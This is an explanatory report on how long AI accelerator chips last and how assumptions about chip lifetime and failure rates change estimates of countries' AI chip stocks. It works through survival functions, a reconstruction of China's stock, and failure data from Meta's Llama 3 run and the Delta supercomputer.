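# How long AI chips last, and what that does to estimates of national chip stocks

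## What does it mean to count the AI chips a country still holds?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI models and sold for use in data centres. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers, and an accelerator is fast because it does many of the multiplications at once. The best-known examples are Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in late 2022, and Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the Beijing firm Cambricon also design accelerators. Nvidia and AMD call theirs GPUs, or graphics processing units, a name that dates from the chips' origin in video games. Gaming GPUs can run small AI models, but most counts leave them out, including those by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power.

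Training and running AI models takes many chips, so researchers and governments have tried to work out how many each country has. Their public estimates usually start from sales, but a chip that a company bought in 2022 may since have failed, been put in storage or left the country, none of which changes the sales figure. Cumulative sales are all the chips that vendors have ever delivered to a country's buyers. The surviving stock is the chips the country still holds that work or could be made to work, whether or not they are running. Attrition is the permanent loss of chips from the surviving stock, through destruction or a failure that nobody repairs.

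### Adding unlike chips together

AI chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be very informative. Estimates therefore usually convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak computing speed by that of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI measures speed in operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format, and uses 16-bit operations for chips that cannot do 8-bit ones. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. One Cambricon Siyuan 590 equals about 0.26 H100e.

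Converting chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) affects losses as much as totals. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 estimate by the China-policy newsletter ChinaTalk, counts some 198,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips as only 62,000 H100e, but each B200, a model from late 2024, as about 2.5. By those figures, a thousand dead A100s reduce a national total by roughly 315 H100e, and a thousand dead B200s reduce it by about 2,500.

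Peak speed is still a crude measure. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese buyers to comply with American export rules, and it counts as only 0.15 H100e. Yet ChinaTalk thinks it is arguably better than an H100 at inference (running a finished model to answer its users), because it can move data in and out of memory so quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes an index from November 2026 that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity for inference in multi-step "agentic" tasks grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit speed. The choice of reference chip is also a convention. David Feith, in a policy argument published by the Hudson Institute, compares American and Chinese output in equivalents of the B300, a newer Nvidia chip, which makes every total smaller. ChinaTalk still uses H100e for lack of a better measure.

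### Why anyone wants a national total

One reason to count a country's AI chips is to judge what it can do with AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) offers policymakers its data for assessing ownership and national competitiveness. Federal Reserve staff (2026) use Epoch AI's data to chart computing capacity by country, and treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because many Chinese systems are not publicly known.

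These totals also inform judgements about policy. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small amount of computing power to Chinese firms. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a model of China's whole supply to estimate the rule's effect. It found that every ten percentage points of China's rented computing power that the rule actually stops would delay China's most advanced computing capacity by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. An error in the estimate of what China already has would carry over into that result.

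The other reason is that states may one day sign an agreement to limit AI development and want to check that everyone is keeping to it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches a system in which each state would report the location and unique identifier of its advanced AI chips to an international body, much as states now declare nuclear material. A rough total is enough for comparing two countries, but inspectors would have to know whether a missing batch of chips burned out or went to a secret site.

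### From revenue to chips

Chip companies seldom publish how many units they sell, so Epoch AI works backwards from money. Its *AI Chip Sales* database, which ChinaTalk and others draw on, handles Nvidia in this way:

1. Take the revenue from data-centre computing that Nvidia reports each quarter. It came to $102.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025.
2. Split that revenue between generations of chip, mostly from what Nvidia's executives tell investors.
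3. Divide each share by an estimated average price. For an H100 or the similar H200 in 2024, the estimate is $25,000 to $32,000.

The estimated number of chips sold depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the H100 and H200, which implies 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each and 5 million at $25,000. For comparison, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had sold 4 million of them outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's full model gives 4.3 million. For Blackwell, the next generation, the model gives about 2.5 million, against Huang's 3 million. Sales estimates therefore contain errors of this size even before losses are subtracted.

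Epoch AI uses different methods for other vendors. It estimates Google's chips from what Google pays Broadcom, which arranges their production, and takes Huawei's numbers from outside analysts. Cambricon's chips are easier to count because its annual report lists the number of units sold in 2025 (117,436). Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips that do not belong in data centres. The database's total for all vendors is about 20 million H100e, more than half of it from 2025.

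The procedure does not subtract chips that have failed or been retired. Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote that owners may already have retired some chips from 2022, and says it leaves out retirements and failures for simplicity. ChinaTalk calls its figure a tally and says it does not allow for chips that have burned out from use. These caveats are easy to lose sight of when the figures are cited elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the cumulative computing power of the leading chips sold in recent years. That is a share of deliveries, and it equals China's share of the surviving chips only if China has lost the same fraction of its computing power as everyone else. How much a total falls when lost chips are subtracted depends on how long chips last and how fast sales have grown.

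### Whose chips are they?

Researchers also differ on what it means for a country to "hold" a chip. The 5% figure counts a chip toward the country where its owner is based, even if the chip runs in a data centre abroad, as many of the big American cloud companies' chips do. Epoch AI's newer import database counts chips by location instead. Based on customs records and domestic production, it puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk counts chips by access. Its April total for China was 2.8 million H100e, or 1.8 million without the roughly 1 million that Chinese firms could rent in other countries.

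The most useful way to count surviving chips is by location. A chip in a Malaysian data centre breaks down and is repaired or scrapped there, whoever rents it. A tenant can also lose access to a chip that still works. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November 2026, after American officials objected. The cancellation reduced the number of chips Tencent could expect to use, but not the number in existence.

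### The states a chip can be in

A chip that has reached a country can be in any of eight states, and it stays in the national count in five of them.

| State | What has happened | In the country's surviving stock? |
|---|---|---|
| Running | The chip is installed and doing work | Yes |
| Idle spare | It works and waits in reserve, or has arrived and waits for installation | Yes |
| Awaiting repair | It has failed, but somebody could fix it | Yes, until the owner gives up or the repair fails |
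| Stored after retirement | The owner has stopped using it and kept it | Yes, if it works or could be made to work |
| Resold at home | It has a new owner in the same country | Yes, once only |
| Resold abroad | It has left for another country | No; it joins the stock of the country that receives it |
| Scrapped | The owner has given it up as waste | No, once a recycler has taken it apart |
| Destroyed | Shredding, melting or an accident has put it beyond any repair | No |

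Retirement is an owner's decision to stop using a chip, which may still work. It changes who uses the chip, or whether anybody does, but not the number of surviving chips. Retired chips are often resold. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* reports that Nvidia, when asked how long its chips last, pointed to a second-hand market in which buyers use older chips for inference and general scientific computing. A resale within one country should leave the country's total unchanged, but a researcher who adds up purchases without noticing that some are second-hand can overstate it.

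Whether a broken chip still counts depends on who can repair it. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service clusters smuggled into China, and it is unclear how well other engineers could fix the hardware. A fault that would put a chip out of use only briefly in Texas might therefore be permanent in Shenzhen, so a country's attrition depends on its access to repair as well as on the chips.

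The largest known discrepancies arise when chips cross borders. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total computing power. One case behind the estimate is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's check of its sites found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. There are only allegations about where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. Customs data show a similar but larger gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion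 of exports.

A chip that moves in this way has left one country's stock for another's, and no attrition has taken place. For a single country the sum is therefore:

*surviving stock = cumulative sales + chips that arrived by other routes − chips resold abroad − attrition*

Cumulative sales here means deliveries into the country, including chips made there. A retired chip stays in the count unless someone later sends it abroad or destroys it, or it breaks in storage and nobody repairs it.

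### Three meanings of "life"

When people say that an AI chip "lasts" a certain number of years, they may mean its physical, economic or accounting life. Physical life is how long the chip can work, including after any possible repairs. Economic life is how long it pays the owner to keep running the chip when newer ones are available. Accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads the chip's cost in its accounts (depreciation).

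A company chooses the accounting life of its hardware, within the rules, and can change it while the hardware stays the same. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) reports that Amazon lengthened its server depreciation schedule from three years to four in January 2020. For a machine that cost $30,000, a change like that cuts the yearly charge from $10,000 to $7,500.

Suppose a cloud company buys an H100 for $30,000 in January 2023 and spreads the cost over three years. By January 2026, its accounts value the chip at nothing. The chip keeps earning money until June, when the company moves it to a warehouse to free up space and electricity for newer models. It would still run at full speed if plugged in. Its accounting life was three years, and its economic life for this owner was three and a half. Its physical life has not ended, so it still adds one H100e to the surviving stock.

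Suppose the same chip had burned out beyond repair in January 2024. It would have left the surviving stock that day, with $20,000 of its cost not yet charged as depreciation.

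## How much does the assumed lifetime change the estimate?

Outsiders almost never learn the date on which a particular chip burned out. At best an analyst can estimate how many chips a country bought in each year, and must then assume how quickly chips disappear as they get older. The calculation takes each year's purchases, multiplies them by the share that should remain at their present age, and adds up the results:

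*surviving stock = sum over past years of (purchases in that year × share remaining at that age)*

The survival function gives the share of chips remaining at each age. Suppose a country buys 100,000 H100e in one year, 250,000 in the next and 625,000 in the third. At the end of the third year, the three batches are on average 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 years old. If about 80% of the first batch, 87% of the second and 96% of the third remain, the country has just under 900,000 of the 975,000 H100e it bought, or 92%.

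In the worked examples below, a chip's "life" is the time until it is lost for good. A survival function based on the age at which owners retire their chips would give only the number of chips in service.

### Three survival functions

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate, the yearly rate at which surviving chips are lost, is the same at every age. If that rate is h, the share of chips left after a years is e^(−ha). An old chip is then as likely as a new one to survive the coming year, which fits losses from accidents and random faults but not from wear. With h = 0.09, about 76% of a batch remains after three years and 58% after six, and a few chips last for decades. That rate is a little below the roughly one failure per GPU every nine years that Epoch AI calculates from one of Meta's large training runs. Some of those failures may not have been permanent, so the rate of permanent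 loss could be lower.

A fixed lifetime is the opposite extreme, in which every chip works until age L and then the whole batch leaves the stock at once. No real population of machines behaves this way, but it is what "a GPU lasts three years" literally means.

The Weibull function, a standard tool of reliability engineering, can describe cases between a constant hazard and a fixed lifetime. The share of chips left at age a is e^(−(a/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes with age. The hazard is constant at k = 1, falls with age when k is below 1, as when faulty units fail early, and rises with age when k is above 1. For very large k, the curve approaches a fixed lifetime. The examples below use k = 3 and a mean life of five years (λ = 5.6), which give a hazard of under 2% a year at age one, about 15% at age three and over 40% at age five. Chips may not actually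 wear out this way.

### While purchases keep growing

If a country's chip purchases have long grown at a steady continuous rate *g*, its annual purchases *a* years ago were e^(−*ga*) times today's. All its past purchases then add up to 1/*g* years of buying at today's rate.

With a constant hazard, each past purchase also shrinks by e^(−ha), so the sum becomes 1/(g + h). Dividing it by 1/g gives the share of cumulative sales that survives:

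*share surviving = g / (g + h)*

With a fixed life L, only the last L years of purchases count:

*share surviving = 1 − e^(−gL)*

According to Epoch AI in October 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so g is the natural logarithm of 2.5, or 0.92. At that rate, 91% of all the computing power ever sold remains with a hazard of 0.09, 97% with the Weibull curve, 94% with a three-year life and 99.6% with a six-year life. Doubling the assumed lifetime from three years to six therefore raises the estimate by about 6%.

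When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, 60% of all the computing power ever sold is less than a year old and 84% is less than two years old. An assumption about chips that are at least four years old therefore affects only 2.6% of the total.

Old chips matter even less in practice because sales have not grown steadily. Epoch AI estimates that sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when buyers rushed to get H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a three-year life would leave 97% of all the capacity ever sold still in use.

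Slower growth makes the lifetime matter more. If sales grew by 20% a year, a three-year life would leave 42% of cumulative sales surviving, and a six-year life 67%. If sales levelled off, the surviving stock would eventually equal yearly purchases times the mean life. A country that buys a million H100e every year would end up with three million on a three-year life and six million on a six-year life. With a constant hazard of 0.09 a year, the mean life is about 11 years, so the country would end up with about 11 million. Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the trend is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

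### After a supply cut-off

Now suppose that purchases grow 2.5-fold a year and then stop altogether. Under a constant hazard the age of the chips is irrelevant, and the stock shrinks by the factor e^(−ht) after t years. Under a fixed life, the chips that remain after t years are the ones that were younger than L − t at the cut-off. Their share of the stock held at that moment is:

*(1 − e^(−g(L − t))) / (1 − e^(−gL))*

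If chips last six years, the only ones still working four years after supply ends are those that were less than two years old when it ended. They make up 84% of the computing power the country held at that point. The table gives the percentage that remains in each year after supply ends.

| Years after cut-off | Constant hazard of 0.09 | Fixed life of 3 years | Fixed life of 6 years | Weibull, mean life 5 years |
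|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| 2 | 84% | 64% | 98% | 85% |
| 3 | 76% | 0% | 94% | 69% |
| 4 | 70% | 0% | 84% | 51% |
| 5 | 64% | 0% | 60% | 32% |
| 6 | 58% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

Four years after the cut-off, the country is estimated to have either none or most of its computing power left, depending on the assumed chip lifetime. The same assumption changed the earlier estimate by only about six per cent, because rapid growth kept the stock young. Once deliveries stop, the stock ages, and the large recent batches reach the ages at which the assumed lifetime determines whether they are still counted. If chips last three years, nearly two-thirds of the stock reaches the end of its life in the third year, because the country bought that share in its last year of supply.

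The assumption that leaves more chips while a stock is growing can leave fewer after supply is cut off. During growth, a three-year life leaves more chips than a constant hazard of 0.09 (94% against 91%), but three years after the cut-off it leaves none, while the constant hazard leaves 76%. A six-year life also leaves more chips than the constant hazard at first, but the order reverses in the fifth year after the cut-off. Checking an assumed lifetime against data from a booming market therefore reveals little about how that country would fare under an embargo.

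### Counting chips instead of computing power

Part of the 2.5-fold growth comes from faster chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, which is also about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of chips in them grew only about 1.6-fold a year. Faster chips account for the remaining factor of about 1.6. Google's TPUs show the same split over a shorter period. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled.

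The relevant g for a count of physical chips is therefore closer to 0.47, the natural logarithm of 1.6. At this lower value, old chips make up more of the total, so losses remove a larger share of it.

| Survival function | Computing power (2.5-fold growth): share of sales surviving | Same, 4 years after cut-off | Chip count (1.6-fold growth): share of sales surviving | Same, 4 years after cut-off |
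|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 0.09 | 91% | 70% | 84% | 70% |
| Fixed life of 3 years | 94% | 0% | 76% | 0% |
| Fixed life of 6 years | 99.6% | 84% | 94% | 65% |
| Weibull, mean life 5 years | 97% | 51% | 87% | 42% |

The cut-off columns again measure what remains of the stock held at the cut-off. The gap between a three-year and a six-year life during growth widens from about six percentage points to eighteen. An analyst estimating how much AI a country can run can use the first pair of columns, but an inspector who has to account for each serial number needs the second. Even while the market was still growing, that inspector would have to explain where up to a quarter of all chips ever delivered had gone.

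### How Epoch AI treats lost chips

In an early 2025 estimate, Epoch AI put the computing power of all installed Nvidia data-centre GPUs at about 4 million H100e after subtracting losses, and estimated that it had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. It assumed that lifespans follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The mean was a compromise between published figures that ranged from three years to more than nine. Epoch AI noted that those figures came from failures that were not always fatal, so chips might last longer than the figures suggest.

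At 2.3-fold growth, g is 0.83, and a bell curve of that shape removes about 3% of cumulative sales. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the equivalent constant hazard, h = gx/(1 − x), where x is the share of all sales that has been lost. A 3% loss corresponds to a hazard of about 0.03.

Epoch AI then reran the estimate with mean lives of three and nine years. The growth rate stayed at 2.3-fold in both cases. The total was 3 million H100e for the three-year mean and 4 million for the nine-year mean, each rounded to a single digit. Much of that difference probably comes from rounding. The steady-growth formula gives a loss of about 16% for a three-year mean, which would put the total near 3.4 million, and about 0.1% for a nine-year mean. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the central estimate was 3.6 to 4.7 million H100e, but that interval came from resampling its data on known clusters and doesn't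 include uncertainty about lifetimes.

In the quarterly figures behind the estimate, growth in new chips far exceeds the loss of old ones. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2024, Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, fell from about 890,000 H100e to 820,000. Over the same six months, the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, rose from 1.4 million to 3 million, a gain more than twenty times the loss. The same data keep the much older Pascal generation at the same figure from late 2018 to the end of 2024, although a mean life of five years implies that most of those chips had died by then. That may be an error, but it barely affects the total, because Pascal made up less than a thousandth of it.

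This estimate does not clearly separate chips that fail from chips that are retired. Epoch AI calls its deduction for dead chips "depreciation", a word it uses elsewhere on the same page for falling prices. It also removes a data centre's GPUs when newer ones replace them, although the old GPUs may have gone to another owner. Epoch AI recognises that such chips can reappear in its data and be counted twice, and it uses the same arithmetic as above to put an upper limit on the error. If GPUs stay in their first data centre for three years, second-hand chips can make up at most 1/2.3³, or one-twelfth, of the total.

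The later sales database does not subtract losses. Epoch AI said in July 2026 that it started the Nvidia figures in 2022 because a chip's typical lifespan is "likely between 3-6 years" and because sales had grown rapidly. In its FAQ, Epoch AI argues that retirements probably have only a small effect on the cumulative stock, and that the last two years of shipments would make up most of it even if chips lasted forever. The formulas support this for the world as a whole. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, ignoring a three-year lifetime overstates the stock by about 7%. That error is small compared with the database's 90% intervals for individual chips, which typically reach a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

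However, this argument depends entirely on growth, and growth in the world market doesn't necessarily mean growth in every country. The argument therefore doesn't justify ignoring losses when using one country's row from the database to judge that country's position some years after an embargo.

### A worked example: China

These figures matter most for China, whose purchases have come in uneven bursts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* treats chips sold to private and state-owned companies based in the People's Republic as one group. For Nvidia, Epoch AI counts the versions made for the Chinese market (the A800, H800 and H20) and the A100s that Chinese firms bought before export controls. It also assigns all Huawei Ascend chips to China. The revenue, prices and unit counts in Epoch AI's sales methodology allow a rough reconstruction of purchases by year, with Cambricon's chips added.

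Nvidia's revenue from computing products was $11.3 billion in 2022. If a fifth of that came from China and each chip cost about $12,000, Chinese firms bought about 185,000 A100-class GPUs, or roughly 60,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's count of 198,000 A100s suggests this is about right.

The following year is harder to estimate. Nvidia took in $38.9 billion, and the chips it made for China, the A800 and H800, made up about a fifth of sales until the US banned them in October 2023. If 60% of that revenue came before the ban, and Chinese buyers split their money evenly between the two chips, they obtained about 140,000 H100e. Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024. In early 2025 it sold another $4.6 billion worth, or about 400,000 chips, before a new ban in April.

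| Year of purchase | Nvidia | Huawei | Cambricon | Total (thousand H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 60 | not counted | not counted | 60 |
| 2023 | 140 | not counted | not counted | 140 |
| 2024 | 150 | 180 | 7 | 337 |
| 2025 | 60 | 530 | 29 | 619 |

The total is about 1.16 million H100e. Epoch AI puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of some 20 million, or slightly more than a million, so the reconstruction is in the right range.

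The estimates of the stock at the end of 2025 apply the survival functions to each year's chips, assuming they were bought on average at mid-year. The last column is for a scenario in which China then receives no chips for four years, even from its own factories.

| Survival function | End of 2025 (million H100e) | End of 2029, no new chips (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| No losses | 1.16 | 1.16 |
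| Constant hazard of 0.09 | 1.04 | 0.73 |
| Fixed life of 3 years | 1.10 | 0 |
| Fixed life of 6 years | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| Weibull, mean life 5 years | 1.12 | 0.53 |

For the end of 2025, the assumed lifetime changes the estimate by at most a tenth. The chips missing from the data matter far more. Smuggled GPUs are the biggest gap, and adding Epoch AI's separate middle estimate of 660,000 H100e would raise the total by 57%. The reconstruction also leaves out chips bought before 2022, Huawei's output before 2024, and the chips of smaller Chinese designers. It excludes computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad, which ChinaTalk now puts at roughly a fifth of China's supply.

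The counts are disputed even for chips that the data include. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, based mainly on figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The US Commerce Department said 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Using the lower number would reduce 2025 purchases by at least 375,000 H100e, several times as much as any of the survival functions removes.

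Deliveries in 2026 are also unclear. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the American government approved the export of 879,868 AI chips to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026. If most were about as fast as an H100, as Nvidia's H200 is, they would equal roughly three-quarters of the whole stock in the table. But the records listed the approved orders as not shipped, and Nvidia says it has stopped sending licensed chips of the Hopper generation. Approved chips that are never shipped should not be counted in China's stock, whatever lifetime is assumed.

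On the figures above, Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million chips in 2024 and 1.3 million in 2025, so the number of chips bought fell even as their total computing power rose by more than 80%. Most of the difference comes from the switch from H20s, which are slow by the 8-bit measure, to Huawei's 910C. If unit purchases stay level, the age of the older chips will soon noticeably affect any count of the chips in stock, well before it affects the total computing power as much.

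The four-year halt is an extreme case, because China makes its own chips and an embargo on finished chips would reduce supply without ending it. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power there, and in the reconstruction Huawei and Cambricon supplied about 90% of the 2025 total. Huawei relied on imported components for some of that output, including processor dies made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. If foreign deliveries stopped at the end of 2025 and the two Chinese firms kept producing about 560,000 H100e a year, China would hold 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2029 with a three-year chip life and 3.2 million with a six-year life. A constant hazard of 0.09 would give 2.6 million.

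## How often do AI chips fail in large clusters?

The constant hazard of 0.09 in the worked examples comes from one Meta training run in 2024. Meta's engineers counted interruptions to the run, though analysts often quote the figure as the rate at which GPUs fail permanently. Other operators have counted server crashes, repair tickets or memory errors, and a few have counted the GPUs they replaced.

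Whatever the event, the usual measure is the annualised failure rate:

*annualised failure rate = failures / chip-years of operation*

A chip-year is one chip running for a year, or 365 chips running for a day. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs that has 50 failures in six months has run for 5,000 chip-years, so its failure rate is 1% a year. Operators often publish the average time between failures instead. Dividing the 8,760 hours in a year by that average, in chip-hours, gives the same rate. The rate can exceed 100%, because a chip can fail, recover and fail again. It equals the hazard rate of the survival functions only if each failure removes a chip for good.

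Reports of failures mix three events:

- **An interrupted job.** Training a large model ties thousands of chips into one computation in which each has to wait for the others, so one bad chip, cable or line of code can stop them all. The chips may be perfectly healthy.
- **A fault that a restart or reset clears.** The chip misbehaves, the operator restarts the program, resets the chip or reboots the server, and the chip goes back to work.
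- **A replacement.** The operator takes the chip out and puts in another.

Only a replacement can lead to attrition, and even then the vendor may repair the old module and return it to use.

### Where 9% a year comes from

In 2024 Meta published a paper on Llama 3, its family of language models, the largest of which it trained on 16,384 H100s. During a 54-day stretch of that run, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and the engineers assigned each stop to a cause. They put 148 down to a faulty GPU and another 72 to the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. That makes 220 interruptions, and the rest is arithmetic:

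1. 16,384 GPUs × 54 days ÷ 365 = 2,424 GPU-years.
2. 220 ÷ 2,424 = 0.091, or about 9% a year.

The choice of which problems to count affects the failure rate more than chance does. Random variation in a count of 220 gives a range of roughly 8% to 10%. Meta's table also lists a few smaller GPU problems, such as errors in on-chip memory and in the small processor that manages the GPU. Including them raises the count to 268 and the rate to 11%, or one failure per GPU every nine years, which is the figure Epoch AI uses. Counting all 419 interruptions would give 17%.

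The 9% figure would be a death rate only if every one of the 220 faults had destroyed a GPU. Meta's table lists what stopped the job, not what happened to the GPU afterward. Many GPUs would have returned to work after a reset, and a GPU that stopped the run twice is counted twice. For the faults Meta recorded, 9% (or 11% with the smaller categories) is therefore an upper bound on permanent loss.

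The ceiling doesn't cover chips that Meta's count left out. GPUs that failed acceptance tests before training began, or died in spare servers, could not have interrupted the run. Meta attributed some interruptions to power supplies and other server parts, and those faults could have damaged GPUs too. If technicians replaced a whole circuit board because of one GPU, they may have removed up to eight. These omissions are probably small next to the overcount from counting every fault as a dead chip, but Meta's paper alone doesn't have enough data to confirm that. The 54-day run was also too short to show whether chips fail more often in their fourth year than in their first.

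Failure counts can miss silent data corruption, in which a processor computes a wrong answer and gives no sign of an error. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* that it caused 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run, or six of the 419. That count includes only the cases that engineers noticed.

Tung and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, simulated permanent defects in a detailed model of a data-centre GPU, using more than three million simulator-hours and 63 small test programs. About 28,000 of the simulated runs ended in a crash, a hang or a reported error, while about 25,000 finished with wrong results and no warning. Because the researchers picked defects that their test programs could reach, the split is a poor guide to how often each outcome happens in a real cluster. The simulations do show that a chip with a permanent defect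 can keep running. Software that looks for impossible values would rarely catch such errors, since only 1% of the corrupted numbers were infinities or "not a number" codes, while about half were zeros.

A chip with such a defect still belongs in the surviving stock, because its owner may not know about the defect or may move the chip to work where an occasional wrong number does little harm.

### What Delta's operators replaced

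Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, is a rare case in which researchers published error counts and replacements for the same GPUs. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) analysed logs for 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days, a total of 11.7 million GPU-hours. They counted "critical errors", which can stop a user's job and often need an engineer's attention. If the same message came from the same GPU within five seconds, they counted it once.

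The A100s produced 14,821 critical errors, and the operators replaced four of them. The H100s produced 1,821, and the operators replaced two. In GPU-years, the A100s ran for about 1,100 and the H100s for 243, which gives these rates:

| Events per 100 GPU-years | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| All critical errors | 1,349 | 749 |
| Errors in the unit that manages memory access | 807 | 714 |
| Errors in the GPU's system processor | 351 | 1.2 |
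| Errors on the links between GPUs | 175 | 0 |
| Uncorrectable memory errors | 3.1 | 9.9 |
| GPUs replaced | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The average A100 in Delta had more than 13 critical errors a year, but a critical error doesn't necessarily mean that the chip has died. The most common error, in the memory-access unit, can come from a bug in a user's program that requests a nonexistent address. Errors in the system processor are more serious. Nearly all of them leave the GPU unusable until an engineer resets it or reboots the server, but it usually works again afterwards.

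A repairable fault can look like a permanent failure for most of a day. In November 2024, an H100 reported a memory error that its built-in correction could not fix, and the user's job failed 11 seconds later. The server took no new jobs for about 19 hours, while the operators cleared it of jobs and reset the GPU so that it could replace the faulty part of its memory with a spare. On average, servicing a failed server took 0.9 hours for the A100s and 2.2 hours for the H100s.

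Per GPU, the H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the A100s. Most of the gap comes from memory size, since Delta's H100s have 96 GB each and its A100s have 40 GB. But per gigabyte, the H100s also had 24% less time between errors. Cui and colleagues suspect that lower signalling voltages and heat trapped in the taller memory stacks are the cause. Both chips have 512 spare memory rows to replace bad ones, although the H100 has more than twice as much memory to protect.

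Apart from memory, the H100s did far better. Their system processors failed three times during the period, and the links between the chips never failed. Cui and colleagues credit better driver software and the design of these H100s, which Nvidia sells in a single module with a CPU. An H100 on an ordinary server board might behave differently.

The replacements follow the same pattern. All four replaced A100s had failed to start up, whereas both replaced H100s had memory faults that they could no longer work around. The H100s had uncorrectable memory errors at an annual rate of 9.9% per GPU, close to the 9% rate of GPU interruptions in the Llama 3 run. But the operators replaced only one H100 for every 12 of these errors, and the GPU remained usable after the other 11.

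Six replacements are too few to estimate a replacement rate precisely. Four A100 replacements in 1,100 GPU-years are compatible with a true rate of 0.1% to 0.9% a year, and two H100 replacements in 243 GPU-years with a rate of 0.1% to 3%. Delta's GPUs were also under fairly little strain. They were liquid-cooled and ran at about 40°C on average, and their average utilisation was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. Meta's training run probably put more strain on its GPUs.

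The counts also leave out Delta's testing period, when errors across the system were about ten times as frequent as they were later. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, an earlier analysis by Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), covers that period and includes Delta's 400 A40s, a less powerful GPU of the A100's generation. Six of the 848 GPUs (0.7%) had double-bit memory errors, in which two bits flip at once and the correction code can detect the damage but not repair it. Most of these errors came during testing, and the operators probably replaced the GPUs. That initial loss is about as large as two years of later replacements. A warranty would normally cover such defects, but a buyer of smuggled chips probably could not get replacements, so the defects would reduce that country's stock.

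A few bad chips can also inflate error counts. In the same data, 61% of all errors were one type of memory fault, and a single GPU produced 99% of those. As a result, few GPUs had an error count near the average.

### Interruptions at Meta's research clusters

Kokolis and colleagues at Meta studied two clusters of A100s that the company's researchers use. According to *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the study covers 11 months and more than 150 million GPU-hours, or about 17,000 GPU-years. That is about seven times the GPU time in the 54 days of Llama 3 training.

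Kokolis and colleagues' best-known result is that a job on 1,024 GPUs met a failure every 7.9 hours on average. That is one failure every 8,090 GPU-hours, or an annual rate of 108% per GPU. The same calculation for the Llama 3 run, counting all 419 interruptions, gives 17%. The study measured how long a large job can run before something stops it, so the 108% figure does not mean that Meta's A100s die more than once a year. The result matters to people who train models but is of little use for counting chips.

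Projections for larger jobs also leave the rate uncertain. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites an estimate from earlier work that a job on 131,072 GPUs would fail every 0.23 hours, or 29% per GPU a year. That is about a quarter of the rate for the 1,024-GPU job. Job failure rates depend on which clusters and faults researchers include, so dividing them by the number of GPUs does not give the failure rate of the chip itself.

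Kulkarni and colleagues, three of whom work at Meta, examined 72,550 repair tickets from four years of one of the company's AI platforms. A ticket shows that someone had to look at the hardware or the software that manages it, but we can't calculate a rate from the total without the number of servers on the platform. The repair times are more useful. Faults within one layer of the system, such as the hardware, took an average of 5.5 days to resolve, while those involving the hardware, its firmware, the management software and the job scheduler together took 36.5 days.

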